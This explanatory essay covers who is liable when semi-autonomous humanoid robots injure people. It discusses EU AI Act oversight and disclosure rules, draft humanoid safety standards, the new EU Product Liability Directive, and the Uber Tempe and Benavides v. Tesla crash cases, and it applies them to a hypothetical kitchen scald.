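The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, resist the habit of trusting its output, override it and stop it. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the conditions that make a stop button usable, except that they do not cover the time a person needs to react.

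In July 2026 the EU changed when and how these duties apply to robots. Under its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as some in employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery is an exception because most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

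*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, stresses that the aim is to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. A Northern Ireland Assembly document explains that the change to the machinery rules also affects Northern Ireland because of its post-Brexit arrangements.

The Commission must carry over requirements including those on design for human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but it need not carry over the article on deployers. The machinery rules might therefore not require a restaurant to put a trained person with real authority in charge of its humanoid, though workplace safety law or another part of the AI Act could. The maker would still have to build a robot that a competent person could oversee.

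Until the new requirements are in place, makers still have to assess risks under the machinery rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to follow current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots as an example of such systems. The guidelines do not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. A single clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but riskier settings, such as health advice or companionship, are likely to need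 reminders.

A maker may skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious, which depends partly on how humanlike the robot is. For physical machines, the European Commission treats visible mechanical parts as evidence that the use of AI is obvious and lifelike imitation as evidence against it. The exception doesn't apply if the robot may meet children, elderly people or others for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI. Most humanoids in homes, hospitals and restaurants would therefore need a notice even if their mechanical parts were visible.

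The rule requires that people be told when they are dealing with software, but not when a human is controlling the robot. It would not have required anyone to correct the people in Barcelona who mistook a human operator for AI. The notice also isn't required if software drafts a robot's replies and a person, as the main speaker, properly reviews and sends each one. A semi-autonomous humanoid that switches between software and an operator during a conversation would need a notice for the AI-generated parts. Privacy law might separately require the maker to disclose that the operator can access the cameras.

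The amendment of July 2026 also makes it unclear whether the AI Act's disclosure rule, Article 50, covers humanoids with high-risk AI. The amended Act lists the only articles that apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50 isn't among them. Read literally, the Act could exempt these humanoids from the rule but not a harmless talking toy. The European Commission's inclusion of humanoids suggests that the rule does cover them, and a court could reach the same result by treating the software that talks and the software that prevents collisions as separate AI systems. The question may not arise before August 2028, when the rules that make AI in regulated products high-risk start to apply.

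### Standards written for humanoids

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but regulators and courts use them as evidence of what a careful maker does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standards for factory arms, driverless trucks and personal robots. According to a proposal to ISO, none of these covered an industrial robot that has to keep its balance.

ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. In mid-2026 it was at the committee stage, when national experts comment on a draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry from the German standards body DIN.

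This draft standard, which people often call the humanoid standard, covers robots that would become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It would not cover a humanoid on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. The humanoid that Ali Pour and colleagues tested on a building site seems to fit that exclusion, because the operator set both with foot pedals. But software moved its legs, and the robot could have fallen on a worker as easily as one that chose its own route could.

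The draft applies only in workplaces that keep the public out. For homes, shops and hospitals, the nearest equivalent is a revised standard for service robots, ISO 13482, which was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. It covers physical contact between robots and people in personal and commercial use (ISO).

Other engineers want standards that take human-likeness into account. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook balance, emotional influence and contact with untrained users. In 2025, a study group at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, recommended that new standards cover how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how they interact with people. These are still recommendations, so a maker can't yet certify a robot against them.

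China has gone further in naming humanoids as a category. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, a trade publication's comparison, describes China's HEIS 2026 as the only complete national standard specific to humanoids. It says China certifies the robot's intelligence, while North America certifies the workspace. Calling HEIS 2026 the only complete standard is a strong claim to rest on a trade source, and a framework that organises many standards can be called complete before engineers have written all the tests it requires.

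Five Chinese government departments issued a separate regulation on humanlike AI behaviour, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Its December 2025 draft covered AI products that communicate and think in humanlike ways and engage people emotionally, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That definition could include a chatbot with no body but would exclude a silent humanoid that stacks boxes.

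| Rule | What triggers the duty | Does human-likeness matter? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | An authorised self-driving feature is switched on | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A hazard, with extra duties for self-evolving behaviour | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | High-risk AI | No |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Direct interaction with AI | Yes, because a lifelike robot is less obviously AI |
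| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | A need for active balancing in an industrial workplace | No |
| China's HEIS 2026 | Being a humanoid | Yes, including its body |
| China's rules on anthropomorphic AI (as drafted) | Humanlike communication and emotional interaction | Yes, its behaviour |

Physical safety rules can sensibly disregard whether a robot has a human form, since hot water from a pan burns equally badly whether a humanoid or a robot arm knocked it over. But a person may stand closer to a humanoid because it seems attentive, and rules based only on the machine's hazards won't cover this risk unless the maker includes people's likely reactions in its risk assessment. The Machinery Regulation gives makers a reason to do so because it requires them to consider foreseeable misuse.

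### Three ways to claim after an injury

An injured person can usually sue on one or more of three legal grounds. The details vary by country, and in the United States by state.

A claim against the operator is normally for negligence. The injured person must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused the injury. An operator who looked at a phone while steering an arm past boiling water would probably lose. An operator who had less than two seconds to notice the danger and stop a self-directed robot has a good defence, since the law doesn't normally expect people to do what no reasonable person could.

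An employer is generally liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by giving one person ten robots to watch. A company that employs its remote operators, as 1X says it does, is therefore usually liable for their negligence, while a company that hires independent contractors often isn't. If the scalded person works in the kitchen, many American states provide workers' compensation under a fixed scheme in place of a claim against their own employer, but they can usually still sue the robot's maker.

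Product liability concerns defects in the machine. In the United States, a claimant typically argues that the maker built the product wrongly, designed it unsafely or failed to warn of a danger. In the EU, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not explicitly cover software. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a robot or supplied over the internet. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data.

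A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after sale. A robot's human-likeness can affect liability because it is part of how the maker presents the robot. If a maker gives a robot eyes that look attentive and advertises it as safe around the family, a judge might hold that people were entitled to expect it to notice someone beside the stove. No court has tested this argument in a case about a humanoid.

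The directive also takes account of the control a maker keeps after sale. Under the old rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. Suppose a humanoid works safely for 14 months, then an update makes it carry its forearm five centimetres lower, so a pan it used to clear is now in its way. Under the new rules, the maker can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold, because the maker controlled the update. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update that safety required, but not for an owner's refusal to install one.

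This idea of control concerns software and changes to the product, so it is unclear how it applies to remote operation. If an employee of the maker steers the arm into the pan, the natural claim is for the employee's negligence. But the directive also covers "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A humanoid that can't do laundry without a person in a headset arguably depends on such a service. If a court agreed, the injured person might be able to claim for a defect without proving the operator was careless. The argument could well fail, because the examples lawmakers had in mind, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, don't involve a person doing the work.

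Evidence is often the hardest part of a case against a maker. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to allow recording of safety-related decisions, but solely to show the authorities that the machine complies, and the data must be kept for only one year. A claimant usually has three years to sue, so someone who sues in the second year might find that the maker has lawfully deleted the best evidence.

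Under the directive, a maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Terms like the $200 cap in 1X's pre-order documents would therefore not limit such a claim in the EU, and a bystander would not have agreed to them anyway.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that Vasquez had been looking at a personal phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

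Its investigators also found serious failings in the car and the company. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in delay, meant to avoid false alarms, held back braking for one second. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one and done too little to counter the out-of-the-loop problem.

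In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber criminally. But Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had paid members of Herzberg's family in a private settlement soon after the crash.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of people like Vasquez a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions.

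The term partly fits Tempe. Uber chose the delay, the disabled brakes and the single driver, but only the driver got a criminal record. However, Vasquez had a means of preventing the death and didn't use it, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. The stronger criticism is that Uber designed a job in which such a failure was likely, and the criminal case didn't address that design. The term would fit a humanoid's supervisor better if the robot gave no warning and its arm reached the pan in two seconds, because even an attentive person might then be too late.

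### The jury in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil case in Florida divided fault between a driver and a carmaker by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

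In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67 per cent. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation was Tesla's one-third share of a total of about $129 million. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, made up more than four fifths of what Tesla owed.

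Tesla argued that the driver's error caused the crash, not a defect in the car (CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). It pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The jury nevertheless found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects to what it sees as a new duty for carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award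 has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

The verdict partly answers Elish. Although the jury heard that the driver, McGee, was badly distracted, it also considered the system's design and Tesla's warnings, and it made Tesla pay far more than its share of the compensation. But it still assigned McGee two thirds of the fault. The Foundation's argument would also use McGee's larger share of the fault to protect Tesla, which is close to what Elish describes. If the appeals court removes the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million.

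The two cases differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison. Tempe was mainly a criminal case about an employee testing an experimental car, while Key Largo was a civil case about a customer driving his own car. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually concentrate on each defendant's own conduct, whereas a civil jury can divide fault among several parties. A civil jury might well have assigned Uber a large share of the fault for Herzberg's death.

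A percentage of fault does not measure how much control a party had. McGee had full control of the accelerator and almost none over Autopilot's design. The 33 per cent is one jury's judgement about conduct, and another jury might have chosen a different number on the same evidence.

### The kitchen accident in court

No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when a semi-autonomous humanoid injures someone. The likely outcomes given here for the four machines are therefore based on general rules and cases about other machines. They assume that the accident happens in a restaurant in the EU in 2027, with equipment that went on sale that year.

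With the joystick arm, the bystander would first claim that the operator was negligent and that the employer is liable for that negligence. The bystander could also claim against the maker if the only camera had a blind spot beside the stove, since the operator had to be able to see that nobody was in the danger zone. The disclosure rule doesn't apply because the arm doesn't interact with anyone through AI.

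The operator of the grasping arm chose the cup, and the software planned the arm's path to it. The bystander's best claim is probably that the software was defective, and the maker's best reply is that it had told users to clear the area around a target first. A court would ask whether that instruction was realistic in a busy kitchen. An operator who ignored it could also be negligent, which would make both the operator and the maker liable.

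With the steered humanoid, most of the attention returns to the operator, because a person moved the arm. Working from another city should make little difference to the operator's duty of care. If the operator was in another country, EU rules would normally apply the law of the place where the scald happened. The result could change if the balancing software moved the arm, which would point to a defect, or if the operator works for the maker, which could then be liable for both the operator's negligence and a defect. In the second case, whether the person or the software moved the arm would matter less to the bystander, since the same company might pay either way.

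With the self-directed humanoid, the maker is the most likely defendant because it designed the planner and could reasonably have foreseen a pan on a stove. The supervisor would be negligent only if a reasonable person could have stopped the robot in time. Someone who only asked for tea probably breached no duty, unless they knew that the robot had knocked things over before. The restaurant might be liable if it put the robot in a narrow kitchen against the maker's instructions.

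How a legal system divides payment among the parties at fault can affect what the bystander collects as much as the percentages of fault do. Suppose the scald costs €30,000 and a court assigns 67 per cent of the fault to an operator and 33 per cent to the maker, as in Key Largo. Under Florida's approach, the maker would pay €9,900 in compensation, and the bystander would have to collect the other €20,100 from the operator or an employer. If neither could pay, the bystander would bear that loss.

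Under the EU directive, another person's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. Once the defect is proved, the bystander could recover the whole €30,000 from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the operator under national law. The percentages still matter to the maker and the operator, but the bystander no longer has to pursue an operator in another city.

These starting points apply whether or not the robot has a face. A humanoid's face could matter later, when a judge asks how much safety people were entitled to expect, or whether it was reasonable for the bystander to stand so close. It may also influence jurors who see a video of the accident, and judges have no established instruction on how much weight jurors should give a robot's apparent carelessness.
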